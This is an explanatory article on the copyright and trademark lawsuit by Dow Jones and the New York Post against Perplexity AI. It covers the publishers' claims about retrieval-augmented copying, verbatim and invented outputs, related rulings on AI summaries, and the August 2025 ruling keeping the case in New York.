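# The copyright lawsuit of Dow Jones and the New York Post against Perplexity AI

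## The parties, the claims and how Perplexity uses articles

*Dow Jones v. Perplexity* is a US copyright and trademark lawsuit over an AI search product that answers questions with text drawn from other people's web pages, including newspaper articles. Dow Jones & Company, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, and NYP Holdings, the parent company of the *New York Post*, sued Perplexity AI on 21 October 2024 in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, the federal court in Manhattan. Judge Katherine Polk Failla is hearing the case, number 24-cv-7984. Dow Jones and Perplexity estimated in their proposed *Civil Case Management Plan and Scheduling Order* (2025) that a jury trial would take 10 to 14 days. By early December 2026, no trial date, settlement or ruling on whether Perplexity infringed anything had become public.

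News Corp owns both publishers. Dow Jones has published *The Wall Street Journal* since 1889 and also runs *Barron's*, MarketWatch and a newswire. The *Post* dates from 1801. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings' *Complaint* (2024) states that the companies earn most of their digital revenue from subscriptions and advertising, and a significant further sum from licensing articles to other firms, including AI companies. Subscriptions and advertising depend on readers visiting the publisher's page, because someone who learns what an article reported without opening it sees no advertisements and doesn't reach the paywall.

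Perplexity is a San Francisco company that had about 150 employees at the end of 2024. Since 2022 it has offered what it calls an answer engine, a search product that answers questions in written text with links to sources, instead of returning a list of links. It has a free version and a subscription version, Perplexity Pro, which cost $20 a month when the suit began. By the summer of 2024 users were asking it about 250 million questions a month, and press reports valued the company at $3 billion. The publishers allege that Perplexity has no newsroom. Its answers are generated by large language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Perplexity uses several, including models from OpenAI and Meta's open-source Llama.

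### One article's path to an answer

The publishers describe, in six steps, what happens when the *Journal* publishes a paywalled story and a Perplexity user asks about its subject later that day. They could not see inside Perplexity's systems, so much of their account is made "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but cannot yet document. The publishers also wrote that only compulsory disclosure could show them all the ways Perplexity reuses their work. Perplexity has itself confirmed some of the steps.

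Perplexity first obtains the story through a crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads their contents. The crawler may be Perplexity's own or one that another firm runs under Perplexity's direction. It fetches the story from the *Journal*'s site or from the site of a company that licenses the *Journal*'s articles. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings add that Perplexity has sometimes ignored robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should not access, but they cite press coverage for this, not their own records. They also quote Perplexity's help page, which confirms in general terms that the product "scours the internet" for material from articles, websites and journals. The quoted passage doesn't identify the sites or whose crawler is used.

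The publishers allege that Perplexity then copies the full text of the story into what they call the RAG index, a searchable store of web content. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means finding relevant documents when a user asks a question and giving them to a language model to write the answer from. The publishers say the index holds hundreds of thousands of their articles, but concede that only Perplexity knows the true extent. They also admit in a footnote that referring to a single index is a simplification, because Perplexity may store content in other ways. They call this copying the most basic violation in the case. In 2024, their evidence for it consisted almost entirely of inferences from the answers they had seen and from Perplexity's descriptions of its own product.

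When a user asks a question, the system selects relevant documents. Perplexity has been quite open about this step. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2024 that the system should always retrieve relevant documents, pick paragraphs from them and use those to write the answer. He described the principle as "you're not supposed to say anything that you don't retrieve". In a letter to the court of 26 December 2024, Perplexity's lawyer James L. Day (2024) wrote that the search engine uses RAG and that Perplexity coordinates "the retrieval of material as inputs" from California.

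Day writes in the letter that the engine locates information "on the internet", while the publishers say in the complaint that it searches a collection Perplexity has already copied. Day mentions copying into an index only as something the publishers allege. Both descriptions could be true of the same product, if it stores some pages and fetches others on demand. The difference could matter because if Perplexity fetched the *Journal* story only when somebody asked about it, the index would hold much less of the publishers' work than they believe. The publishers seem to have anticipated this, since they say under Count One that the copies "may be retained" in the index, which is weaker than their language elsewhere.

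Perplexity then puts the selected text and the user's question into the model's context window, the text that a language model works from when it writes an answer. This makes another copy. The publishers allege that each such copy is a separate infringement, but admit that they do not know how many copies the process makes. Srinivas's description supports the claim that the model is given the text, since it cannot write from paragraphs it has not received, but does not show how many copies are made.

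Nobody disputes that the model then writes an answer and that the user sees it with citations and links. Day called these answers "concise, accessible summaries" of factual information. The publishers say that some answers reproduce whole articles word for word, some paraphrase them, and some contain text that neither newspaper ever printed.

The publishers also believe that Perplexity stores every answer, including any sentences from the *Journal*, in a second database for analysis and other purposes. They give no evidence for this in their 2024 complaint.

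Judge Failla (2025) set out the main parts of this sequence in *Opinion and Order*, when she refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' well-pleaded allegations as true and decides only whether the case can go on, so she did not find that the sequence happened.

### Retrieval and training

Some news reports wrongly described the suit as one about training. The Washington Times (2024) wrote that News Corp accused Perplexity of using its content to train a model, a few lines above a quotation from the complaint about "inputs into its internal database". Bloomberg Law made the same mistake in its headline, *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025), and Silicon UK's *Perplexity Boss Surprised After New Corp Sues* described the product as trained on web content. The mistake is easy to make because many of the best-known copyright suits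 against AI companies do concern training.

Training happens before users ask any questions. A developer runs an enormous quantity of text through a model and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts words well. Afterwards the model runs without the text, and it can be very hard to tell what it retains of any one article. RAG doesn't change the model's internal numbers. The software takes the article from a store or a website and supplies it to the model for a single answer. An answer this afternoon can therefore use a story published this morning, even if the model's training ended a year ago. Perplexity could also keep the story out of later answers by deleting it from the store and not fetching it again.

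Dow Jones and NYP Holdings themselves distinguish assembling sources for a RAG index from assembling text for training or for fine-tuning, which is a shorter round of further training for a particular task. They remark that news articles make useful training material, but none of their counts rests on training. They ask the court to order the destruction of indexes, databases and copies, and do not mention a model. A claim about training would also have been partly a claim against other companies, because Perplexity runs on models that OpenAI and Meta trained.

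The difference changes what the publishers can see from outside. An answer engine that cites its sources leaves a trail from the answer back to the article, and the attorney James Rubinowitz, whom Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* quotes, thinks that Perplexity likely "shot itself in the foot" by providing one. I would not lean on the trail too heavily

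A citation identifies the page that the system used, but it does not show how much of the page Perplexity copied or how long it kept the copy.

### The three counts

US copyright law gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, chiefly to reproduce it, to make derivative works such as adaptations and abridgements, to distribute copies, and to perform or display it in public. Anyone who does these things without permission infringes, unless a defence applies. The publishers bring two copyright counts, one over the copying of articles into Perplexity's system and one over the answers it produces, and a third count under trademark law.

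Count One, the input claim, concerns the copying of articles into the RAG index. On the publishers' theory, Perplexity infringes as soon as it makes the copy, whatever its answers later look like. The publishers would therefore not need to compare answers with articles, and the count would cover articles that no user ever asked about. However, it depends on facts about Perplexity's internal systems.

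Count Two, the output claim, covers word-for-word and nearly word-for-word reproductions in Perplexity's answers, as well as summaries and abridgements. It also covers any extra copies the system makes while answering and the suspected archive of past answers. Copyright protects an author's wording and, to a degree, the selection and arrangement of the material, but not the facts, however much they cost to find. If the *Journal* reveals that a manufacturer is running short of a part, any competitor may report the shortage but may not reprint the *Journal*'s paragraphs about it. A reproduced article is therefore a fairly plain case of copying, but a summary is much harder to judge because a good one may carry over little except facts.

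Count Three is brought under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. It concerns hallucinations, which are false text that a language model presents as fact, in this case as something the *Journal* or the *Post* published. Copyright doesn't cover invented text because nothing was copied. The publishers say they lose the value of their names. They plead false designation of origin, which means misleading people about who made or approved something, and dilution, which means weakening the distinctiveness or reputation of a famous mark.

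In their copyright counts, the publishers repeatedly quote the slogan "Skip the Links", which was the first reason listed under "Why Choose Perplexity?" on the company's website. They quote it because it supports their claim of substitution, meaning that readers use the copy in place of the original. Encyclopaedia Britannica, which sued Perplexity separately in September 2025, relies on the same page. Britannica (2025) quotes the page's promise of "a single, comprehensive answer that summarizes everything you need to know" and adds that Perplexity appears to have since removed the catchphrase.

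The slogan is good evidence of what Perplexity was selling in 2024 but poor evidence of what readers did, since people do not always use a product as advertised. The same page also promoted the citations, telling users that trusted news outlets and other sources backed every answer. Perplexity says the citations give the publishers credit. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings argue that visible sources make users trust the answer and feel less need to check it, though they plead that effect, too, on information and belief.

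### Three complaints and a disputed letter

The publishers have filed three versions of the complaint, partly because of a letter they sent Perplexity in July 2024. The letter set out their legal objections and offered to discuss a licence. In the October complaint, they stated that "Perplexity did not bother to respond." Three days after the filing, Perplexity said in a blog post that it had replied to the letter the same day and that "instead of continuing the dialogue, they filed this lawsuit," Reuters reported.

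The publishers changed the passage in a first amended complaint, filed on 11 December 2024 apparently to correct it, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits. In the new version, as National Law Review's *Generative AI Meets Generative Litigation* recounts, they acknowledge that Perplexity seemingly responded by offering information about its revenue-sharing model, but object that the model neither pays copyright holders adequately nor protects their content. That model was presumably the Publishers' Program, announced on 30 July 2024, under which Perplexity would share an unspecified part of its advertising revenue. A reader commenting on the blog's *Dow Jones files Second Amended Complaint v. Perplexity AI* (2025) notes that the publishers say they never received the email. If so, the two accounts are compatible, because the email was sent but never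 arrived.

Whether Perplexity answered the publishers' letter matters little to the copyright counts, because a reply would not decide whether it infringed. It matters more to whether any infringement was wilful, for which courts can award higher damages. Perplexity's account that it replied the same day could count against it on that issue, because it would mean the company knew in July 2024 that the publishers objected and wanted to discuss a licence. Dow Jones and Perplexity later told the court that their representatives had met in January 2025 to discuss an early settlement.

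The December complaint also raised the number of copyrighted works at issue from 326 to 336, according to MediaPost's *Dow Jones Faceoff*. The publishers say Perplexity copied hundreds of thousands of articles. The number of works doesn't indicate the number of articles, because the publishers describe single articles as registered "as part of" a numbered registration for the newspaper.

The owner of an American work must register it with the US Copyright Office before suing. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that applying is not enough and that the Office must have acted on the application before the owner sues. Day objected to the ten additions because the Office had not yet acted on them in October 2024, but Failla let them stay in the case.

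The second amended complaint, filed on 28 January 2025, is the version now in force. It has the same three counts and is ten pages longer. According to the same reader's comment, most of the new material concerns Perplexity's ties to New York, because by then the company was arguing that the case belonged in California.

### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity first replied publicly, in the October 2024 blog post quoted in Maginative's *Perplexity Fires Back at News Corp Lawsuit*. It said it was "disappointed and surprised" and maintained that its practices followed long-established legal norms. It also said the common theme of the suits against AI companies was a wish that "this technology didn't exist". That remark fits these plaintiffs badly, because News Corp had already licensed its content to OpenAI and the publishers had also offered to discuss a licence with Perplexity.

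Perplexity filed its answer only after Failla refused in August 2025 to dismiss the case. In US procedure, an answer is the document in which a defendant responds to the complaint's allegations and lists its defences. Perplexity's central defence to the copying, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI*, is that "compiling copyrighted content to create a searchable database" has long counted as fair use. This defence addresses the input claim. It is a statement of law that assumes such a database exists, and it does not show whether Perplexity's database contains whole *Journal* articles, or for how long.

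Perplexity's usual response to the output claim is that "you can't copyright facts," as its spokesperson Jesse Dwyer said when CNN brought a similar suit. That is correct, and it helps Perplexity defend summaries, but not answers that repeat an article's sentences. Neither argument answers the trademark count, in which the publishers complain that the text was made up.

Fair use is a defence in US copyright law that allows some unlicensed copying, and courts judge it by four statutory factors. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it does something new with the work. The second is the nature of the work, with factual writing getting less protection than fiction. The third is how much of the work the defendant took, and the fourth is the effect on the market for the work, including substitution and lost licence fees. The publishers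 must show that Perplexity copied protected expression from their articles, and Perplexity must then prove that its use was fair.

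## What the publishers' test queries produced

Dow Jones and NYP Holdings first supported the output claim with screenshots of four Perplexity answers in their 2024 complaint. The answers drew on three articles, and the publishers attached the printed versions for comparison. They call the person who typed the requests only "a user", though it was presumably someone working for them.

| Article | Product | Request | Result |
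|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Post* column on the New York Mets, 23 June 2024 | Perplexity Pro | What the paper's lead sports columnist had recently said about the Mets, then the full text of one of the pieces Perplexity listed | The whole column, word for word |
| Paywalled *Wall Street Journal* front-page story, 31 July 2024 | Free version | Wording not given in the publishers' description | A detailed summary |
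| *Post* article, 17 August 2024 | Perplexity Pro | The full text of the article | The first 139 words verbatim, then five invented paragraphs |
| The same *Journal* story | Not stated | Key quotes from the article | Several quotations, of which only the phrase "limited inventory and production capability" was real |

Both answers with long verbatim passages came from Pro, and both took their text from the *Post*. The publishers give no example of a *Journal* story reproduced at length. They believe that paying subscribers are more likely to get an article's text than users of the free version, but they do not report testing the same request on both versions. They also say that Pro can produce anything from three full paragraphs to an entire *Post* article, but not how often they tried.

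The two answers with invented text are also relevant to the input claim, but they help the publishers less than one might expect. The publishers believe Perplexity's index holds every word of theirs that it could reach. If the system had put the whole August article into the model's context window, the model could have kept copying after word 139. Perhaps it had only the opening, because the system selected a few paragraphs or the crawler reached only a preview. This inference is weak, though, because models also depart from text they do have. The *Journal* answers are similarly puzzling, because an accurate summary followed by false quotations might mean the model was working from another outlet's account of the story. Perplexity's stored copies might settle this, but screenshots can't.

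### Text copied word for word

Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the combined copyright suits against OpenAI, wrote in an April 2025 opinion that a copyright owner must show that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the parts of the work that copyright protects (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

The Mets column easily meets both requirements. Nobody writes a whole newspaper column in the same words and order by chance, and Perplexity had identified the article just before reproducing it. Similarity is also easy to judge, because the answer consists of the columnist's own sentences. The same reasoning applies to the 139 words from the August article, although that extract is shorter.

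What the user typed also matters. The *New York Times* and the *Daily News* group had filed examples of ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and Stein described how they got them. In one set, every prompt quoted part of an article and ChatGPT supplied a further excerpt, nearly always breaking off mid-sentence. Other excerpts took several prompts to extract and came out in a different order from the original. The user who obtained the Mets column, however, supplied none of its text. The only contrived part of the exchange is the second request, which asked outright for the full article. Perplexity argues that whoever types such a request makes the copy.

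Defendants seldom try hard to deny that verbatim text is similar. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, asked the same court to dismiss parts of a suit by a group of news and magazine publishers. News/Media Alliance's *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss* notes that Cohere did not challenge the claims over full copies and substantial excerpts. The alliance is the plaintiffs' trade association, but here it is only describing what Cohere filed.

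### Summaries and the rule that facts are free

The summary of the *Journal* story is a much harder case. Judges usually ask whether an ordinary reader would overlook the differences between two works and conclude that one was copied from the other. For a work that mixes protected and unprotected material, as any news story does, they apply a "more discerning" test, in which they set aside the unprotected parts and compare only the rest.

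Copyright in a news story protects the wording and any originality in the choice and order of the material. Suppose a reporter opens with a factory manager looking at an empty loading bay, moves to the national figures and returns to the manager at the end. A summary that starts and ends at the same loading bay and keeps the reporter's adjectives copies more than facts.

The main precedent is *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), which concerned a business rather like Perplexity's. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews the Manhattan judges' decisions, held that most of Comline's English abstracts of Japanese business news infringed because they closely followed the content and order of the original articles. It is still difficult to decide when a news summary infringes, and two Manhattan judges have reached different results on summaries written by AI.

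Stein ruled first, in a case against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organisation, had sued them over what it called abridgments, meaning detailed summaries of its articles, often in bulleted lists. Tech Policy Press' *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* recounts that Stein reviewed roughly a dozen pages of these and found them "not substantially similar, qualitatively or quantitatively" to the articles, because they differed in style, tone, length and sentence structure. He dismissed that part of the claim without waiting for further evidence, which a judge may do when the two texts can be compared directly.

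In October 2025 Stein let a claim over summaries of novels go ahead. One example was ChatGPT's detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that Stein thought a jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel because it repeated the plot, characters and themes. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes Stein describing the summaries as attempts to condense "central copyrightable elements". Stein contrasted them with the earlier news summaries, since retelling the events of a novel takes something the novelist created, while a reporter does not make up the events in a news story. Stein expressed no view on whether the summaries of novels might be fair use.

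On 13 November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the publishers' claim over Cohere's "substitutive summaries". Cohere's Command language models can use RAG to fetch news articles and answer from them, as Perplexity's product does. Cohere argued that the summaries put the facts into new sentences and differed from the articles in tone, style, length and sentence structure, the features Stein had relied on in April. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), some outputs were nearly identical to the articles and included several paragraphs copied whole. McMahon also declined to set a minimum amount of copying, reasoning that a word count alone can't determine infringement.

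The two news rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) divides McMahon's 75 examples into 50 articles reproduced verbatim and 25 mixtures of verbatim copying and close paraphrase, so every example contained some copied wording. The blog suggests that Cohere may have had summaries with less copying in mind, but that McMahon did not read the argument that way. Stein considered mostly bullet points. Neither judge held that a summary of a news story infringes when it restates only the facts in new words. Neither ruling binds Failla. Stein decided that the summaries before him did not infringe, whereas McMahon decided only that the publishers might be able to prove that Cohere's did.

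On this reading, the *Journal* summary has to be compared with the article line by line. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings call the summary "in-depth" and "detailed" and say it replaces the article, but in describing it they do not identify a sentence or sequence that it took. Perplexity has since raised this issue in a similar suit that CNN filed in May 2026. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Complaint* (2026), it argues that a news publisher has to identify the protected elements so that a court can strip out the facts and compare the rest. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings could probably do this for some answers, but they have not done it in public for this one. If the summary turns out to be a list of facts, Stein's April ruling is a serious obstacle.

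The summary might keep readers away from the *Journal*, which matters to fair use but doesn't help show that Perplexity copied anything protected. A lawyer whom Bloomberg Law interviewed about other newspapers' suits against Perplexity said the newspapers were arguing that the summaries are "an economic replacement for our product". A good summary may well be such a replacement even if it copies no protected wording.

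Under the narrow US doctrine of "hot news" misappropriation, a publisher can sometimes stop a competitor from taking fresh facts. The *Times* and the *Daily News* group tried it against OpenAI and lost. The doctrine requires free-riding, which the Second Circuit describes as selling someone else's news as though the seller had gathered it. Stein found that the outputs and prompts identified the newspapers as the source. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings did not plead hot news misappropriation, and Perplexity's citations would have made the claim hard to win.

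### Invented text and the trademark claim

For the five invented paragraphs and the false quotations, the publishers rely on their trademark count, whose two theories require different proof.

To prove false designation of origin, the publishers must show that Perplexity used their marks in commerce in a way likely to mislead people about where the text came from, or about whether the newspapers sponsored or approved it. The confusion must be likely among an appreciable number of ordinarily prudent customers. Courts in the Second Circuit weigh eight factors, known as the *Polaroid* factors after an earlier case, which include the strength of the mark, how directly the two businesses compete, any evidence of actual confusion and any bad faith.

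Dilution law doesn't require confusion, but it protects only famous marks. The owner must show that the mark was already famous when the defendant began using it in commerce, and that the use is likely to blur or tarnish it. Blurring makes a mark less distinctive. One textbook example is Buick aspirin, an imaginary product that would weaken the link between the name and the cars. Tarnishment harms a mark's reputation by associating it with something shoddy or unsavoury.

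The publishers should have little trouble with the fame requirement. In the April 2025 opinion, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York found that the *New York Daily News*, the *Chicago Tribune*, the *Denver Post* and the *Mercury News* had adequately alleged fame, citing more than a century of circulation, readers in all 50 states and several Pulitzer Prizes. The *Journal* has 39 Pulitzers, and the *Post* claims to be America's oldest continuously published newspaper. In a later suit by the digital publisher Ziff Davis, however, *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) found adequate allegations of fame for only one of seven marks, MASHABLE. The others failed because Ziff Davis had described well-known websites without showing that the public recognised the marks themselves.

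In both cases, OpenAI had challenged the federal dilution claims by disputing fame, so Stein did not have to decide whether hallucinations harm a newspaper's name. Harm is harder for the publishers to show than fame. Blurring does not fit well, because Perplexity uses "New York Post" to mean the *New York Post*. Tarnishment fits better, since the publishers say that people value their names for accuracy and that Perplexity attaches those names to fabricated reporting. But they identify no reader who thought less of either paper because of it.

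The Cohere decision helps Dow Jones and the Post more with confusion. When a user of Command asked for a particular article with RAG switched off, the program often made one up and put the publisher's name on it. McMahon held that users could plausibly mistake such text for the publisher's own. Loeb & Loeb adds that she did not require examples of real people being confused at that stage, and thought confusion more plausible because the publishers had announced licensing deals with other AI companies. News Corp has such a deal with OpenAI, so a reader might reasonably assume that Perplexity has one too. Command invented articles when it was not retrieving anything, whereas Perplexity's product is supposed to say only what it has retrieved, which could make its inventions more believable.

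Perplexity gave its fullest reply to claims of this type in its August 2026 motion against CNN, where it denied claiming an affiliation with the network. CNN had complained about an answer that listed CNN among the launch partners of Comet Plus, Perplexity's premium news bundle. Perplexity said the answer was accurate because the two companies had negotiated a partnership effective 1 October 2025, though they later ended it. This is a reasonable reply to CNN, but it has little to do with the complaint by the *Post* and the *Journal* that Perplexity attributed text to them that they never published.

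Perplexity's second reply is nominative fair use, which in trademark law means using a mark to refer to its owner's product. It is separate from fair use in copyright. Courts in the Second Circuit add three considerations to the *Polaroid* factors: whether the defendant needed the mark to identify the product, whether it used no more of the mark than necessary, and whether it suggested an endorsement. Perplexity says that it cannot cite a CNN article without writing "cnn", that the name appears only as a small link, and that a link is not an endorsement. It also says that CNN, as the plaintiff, has to explain why the use is confusing.

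That argument looks strong for an accurate citation but is much weaker for invented text, because the name then identifies an article that doesn't contain the words attributed to it. The user who asked for the August article got 139 genuine words followed by five false paragraphs, all presented as the *Post*'s. McMahon did not decide the point in Cohere's case, but doubted that the defence would apply.

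Perplexity's third reply is that CNN merely asserts dilution. CNN's one example was a set of nonsensical quotations attributed to Mikel Arteta, the manager of the football club Arsenal. Perplexity called this a glitch that no reasonable user would blame on CNN, and pointed out that the answer included a warning that the quotations seemed "garbled or mistranscribed". In the *Post* and *Journal* examples, the publishers describe false text that followed genuine text or an accurate summary, and they mention no warning, so a reader would have had less reason to be suspicious.

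A convincing fake strengthens the confusion claim but may not strengthen the tarnishment claim. It may mislead more people without giving them a reason to think the newspaper careless, at least until somebody checks it. Evidence of what readers believed and what they thought of the papers afterwards, such as a survey, would help the publishers more than further screenshots.

### How often it happens

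The four answers show what Perplexity's product could do in 2024 but not how often it did so, because the publishers selected them and do not say how many other requests they made. The publishers say that false attributions happen "not infrequently" and that questions about their papers carry "a high probability" of misrepresentation, but they give no figures for either claim.

Who generated the examples matters less at the start of a lawsuit. OpenAI objected that Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had generated the examples in its complaint. Judge Stein replied that if ChatGPT would produce such copies for Ziff Davis, it had plausibly produced them for other people. Judge McMahon likewise accepted tests by the publishers' investigators as reason to expect that discovery would turn up more examples.

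The same tests may carry less weight later in the case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World cites *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a British case in which the judge recognised that copies made by a plaintiff's investigators prove less than copies made by real users in normal use. According to the blog, such evidence loses most of its value if investigators had to use adversarial techniques and break the product's terms to get it. The requests in the table are hard to describe that way. Asking what a columnist said about the Mets is an ordinary use of a search product, and asking for the article afterwards requires no skill, though it may be uncommon.

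Perplexity has also raised this objection in its other cases. In a February 2026 motion against the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026), it described the publishers' prompts as "highly atypical, litigation-driven 'user' behavior". In the CNN case, where CNN listed nearly 20,000 works and gave specific examples for seven, Perplexity argued that a court must consider each work separately and cannot assume that the rest were copied as well. The same argument would apply to Dow Jones and NYP Holdings, who gave examples from three articles in a case about hundreds of thousands.

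Perplexity also said that evidence would contradict any claim that its users typically write prompts like CNN's, but it did not submit that evidence with the motion. Perplexity's own user-activity logs are the best record of what people actually ask.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study from outside the litigation published in March 2025, measured how often AI search tools get their sources wrong. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within its first three results. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version had the lowest error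 rate, at 37 per cent, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94 per cent.

The Tow Center researchers supplied real text and asked where it came from, whereas the publishers named an article and asked for its text. The 37 per cent therefore shows that Perplexity often attached the wrong source to real reporting, even when the right one was easy to find, but it is not a rate of invented journalism. The paid products got more answers right than the free versions but also more wrong, because they declined to answer less often.

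In the same study, Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles whose publishers had blocked its crawler. This suggests that Perplexity may have ignored the block but doesn't prove it, since Perplexity could have found the passages quoted on other sites or obtained them from a licensed copy.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31 per cent. Perplexity again did best, with significant problems in 30 per cent of its answers, against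 76 per cent for Gemini. But these figures cover inaccuracy and missing context as well as false attribution, so only some of the problems resemble those in the *Post* and the *Journal*'s complaint.

An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, comes closer to the "key quotes" example. BBC journalists asked the same four assistants 100 questions about the news and checked the quotations that the answers attributed to BBC articles. They found that 13 per cent had been altered or did not appear in the cited article. That figure combines all four products and isn't Perplexity's own rate, but it makes the false *Journal* quotations seem less unusual. All three studies tested products from after the complaint, and those products have changed a great deal since. None of the researchers asked for the full text of an article, so their results don't show how often Perplexity would have reproduced something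 like the Mets column.

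## The August 2025 ruling that kept the case in New York

On 21 August 2025 Judge Failla refused to dismiss the publishers' lawsuit or move it to California. In a 61-page opinion, she ruled on which court should hear the case and whether ten of the works belonged in it. She did not decide whether Perplexity copied any articles, whether fair use would excuse any copying, or whether the publishers lost readers or money.

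Perplexity had not asked her to decide those things. A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a complaint for failure to state a claim, and the judge then considers only whether the allegations, if true, would plausibly entitle the plaintiff to win. OpenAI and Cohere both tried this, which is why Stein and McMahon had to compare summaries with articles. Perplexity tried it only on the claims over the ten works. Day had told the court in his December 2024 letter that a full record would show the claims "fail on the merits for a host of reasons", but that the motion would address "threshold problems". The judge has therefore not tested the publishers' account of the RAG index, even by the lenient standard that the claims against Cohere met.

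The standard for jurisdiction was similarly low. The publishers had to show that the court had authority over Perplexity, but because Failla held no evidentiary hearing, they needed only to allege facts that would establish it if a jury later believed them. She resolved doubts in their favour. Some of her sentences are therefore easy to misread as findings of fact. She wrote, without "allegedly", that the inputs cause Perplexity's website to produce "answers that are reproductions or detailed summaries" of the publishers' works, but a footnote near the start explains that she drew her facts from the complaint.

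Several reports credited the publishers with more than they had won. MediaPost called the ruling a "key victory" based on Failla's "analysis of the facts", though she had mostly analysed allegations. The headline *New York Court Upholds News Outlets' Copyright Claims Against Perplexity AI* is also wrong, since she upheld only the publishers' right to bring those claims in Manhattan. *Perplexity AI loses bid to dismiss or transfer News Corp copyright case* (Brittain, 2025) described the suit as one about training and said that Perplexity "did not demonstrate" that the court lacked jurisdiction, though Perplexity never had the burden of proving that. Perplexity did have to justify a move to California, which the article mentions in the same sentence. *News outlets’ copyright claims against Perplexity AI survive in New York* (Whitford, 2025) was more accurate in calling the ruling an "incremental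 win".

### Perplexity's business in New York

A court's authority over a defendant is called personal jurisdiction. A plaintiff can sue a company over anything in the states where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, which for Perplexity are Delaware and California. In any other state, the claim must be connected to something the company did there. Perplexity argued that it had built its product in California and offered it to the whole world, so having some users in New York did not give a court there jurisdiction. Failla had already cast doubt on this argument at an hour-long hearing in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Critiques Perplexity AI’s Efforts to Ditch Dow Jones Suit* (2025).

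Under the first ground in New York's long-arm statute, the state's courts can hear a claim against an out-of-state company if the company transacts business in New York and the claim arises from that business. Failla thought Perplexity clearly transacted business there. It had registered to do business in the state, rented an office in Manhattan, and employed its co-founder and Chief Strategy Officer in the city. In September 2024 it was advertising four engineering jobs in New York. It also recruited "Campus Strategists" at New York colleges, who got free Pro accounts in return for promoting the product.

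Perplexity's advertising also featured New York. A page on its website, "Discover New York with Perplexity", offered help finding restaurants and hotels. A billboard in Times Square congratulated the company on the number of questions it had answered the previous month, and its chief executive posted a photograph of a Tesla Cybertruck with Perplexity's name on it parked in the square.

Some of these contacts look weak on their own. Day wrote that just 5 of Perplexity's 118 US employees were based in New York when the suit began, in a rented coworking space. Perplexity also said that its advertisements were meant for out-of-town visitors or that a third party had paid for them, which is plausible for a billboard congratulating Perplexity. Failla was "not convinced" and weighed the contacts together. She agreed with Perplexity that an interactive website is not enough by itself, even if it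 sells subscriptions to New Yorkers. The advertisements mattered because they suggested that Perplexity had sought customers in New York.

The publishers also had to connect each of their three counts to this business. The Second Circuit requires only that a claim not be "completely unmoored" from what the defendant did in the state.

The link to New York was weakest for the input claim. Day had written that none of the New York employees was responsible for developing the RAG technology, but Perplexity acknowledged in a later sworn statement that its New York engineers were "largely responsible for back-end infrastructure", which included maintaining the website. Failla reasoned that Perplexity uses the copied articles to produce answers, which it sells on the website those engineers help to run. This fits a little awkwardly with the publishers' theory of Count One, that copying an article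 into the index infringes copyright regardless of what the answers look like. The publishers needed the answers to tie the copying to New York, but they will probably want to keep the copying and the answers separate when they argue about infringement. They can do both, because a claim may be related to a company's business in the state without depending on it.

On the output claim, Perplexity objected that the publishers had not shown that any user in New York had ever received one of their articles. In its reply brief, quoted in MLex's *Perplexity AI files reply for dismissal of NYP, Dow Jones' US copyright case* (2025), Perplexity attributed the test answers to an employee of the publishers who had managed to "coax" them out after "an undisclosed number of attempts". It argued that these answers were not evidence of what anyone else had asked for or received.

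Manhattan judges have disagreed about whether a plaintiff must point to an actual sale in the state. In *Creative Photographers v. Grupo Televisa* (2025), the court found no jurisdiction because the plaintiff had not alleged that the websites had made a sale in New York. In *WowWee v. Meirly* (2019), the court found it sufficient that the defendants had probably made sales there, even though the plaintiffs could not document them. Failla took the same approach as *WowWee*, citing the New York page, the billboard and the students' Pro accounts.

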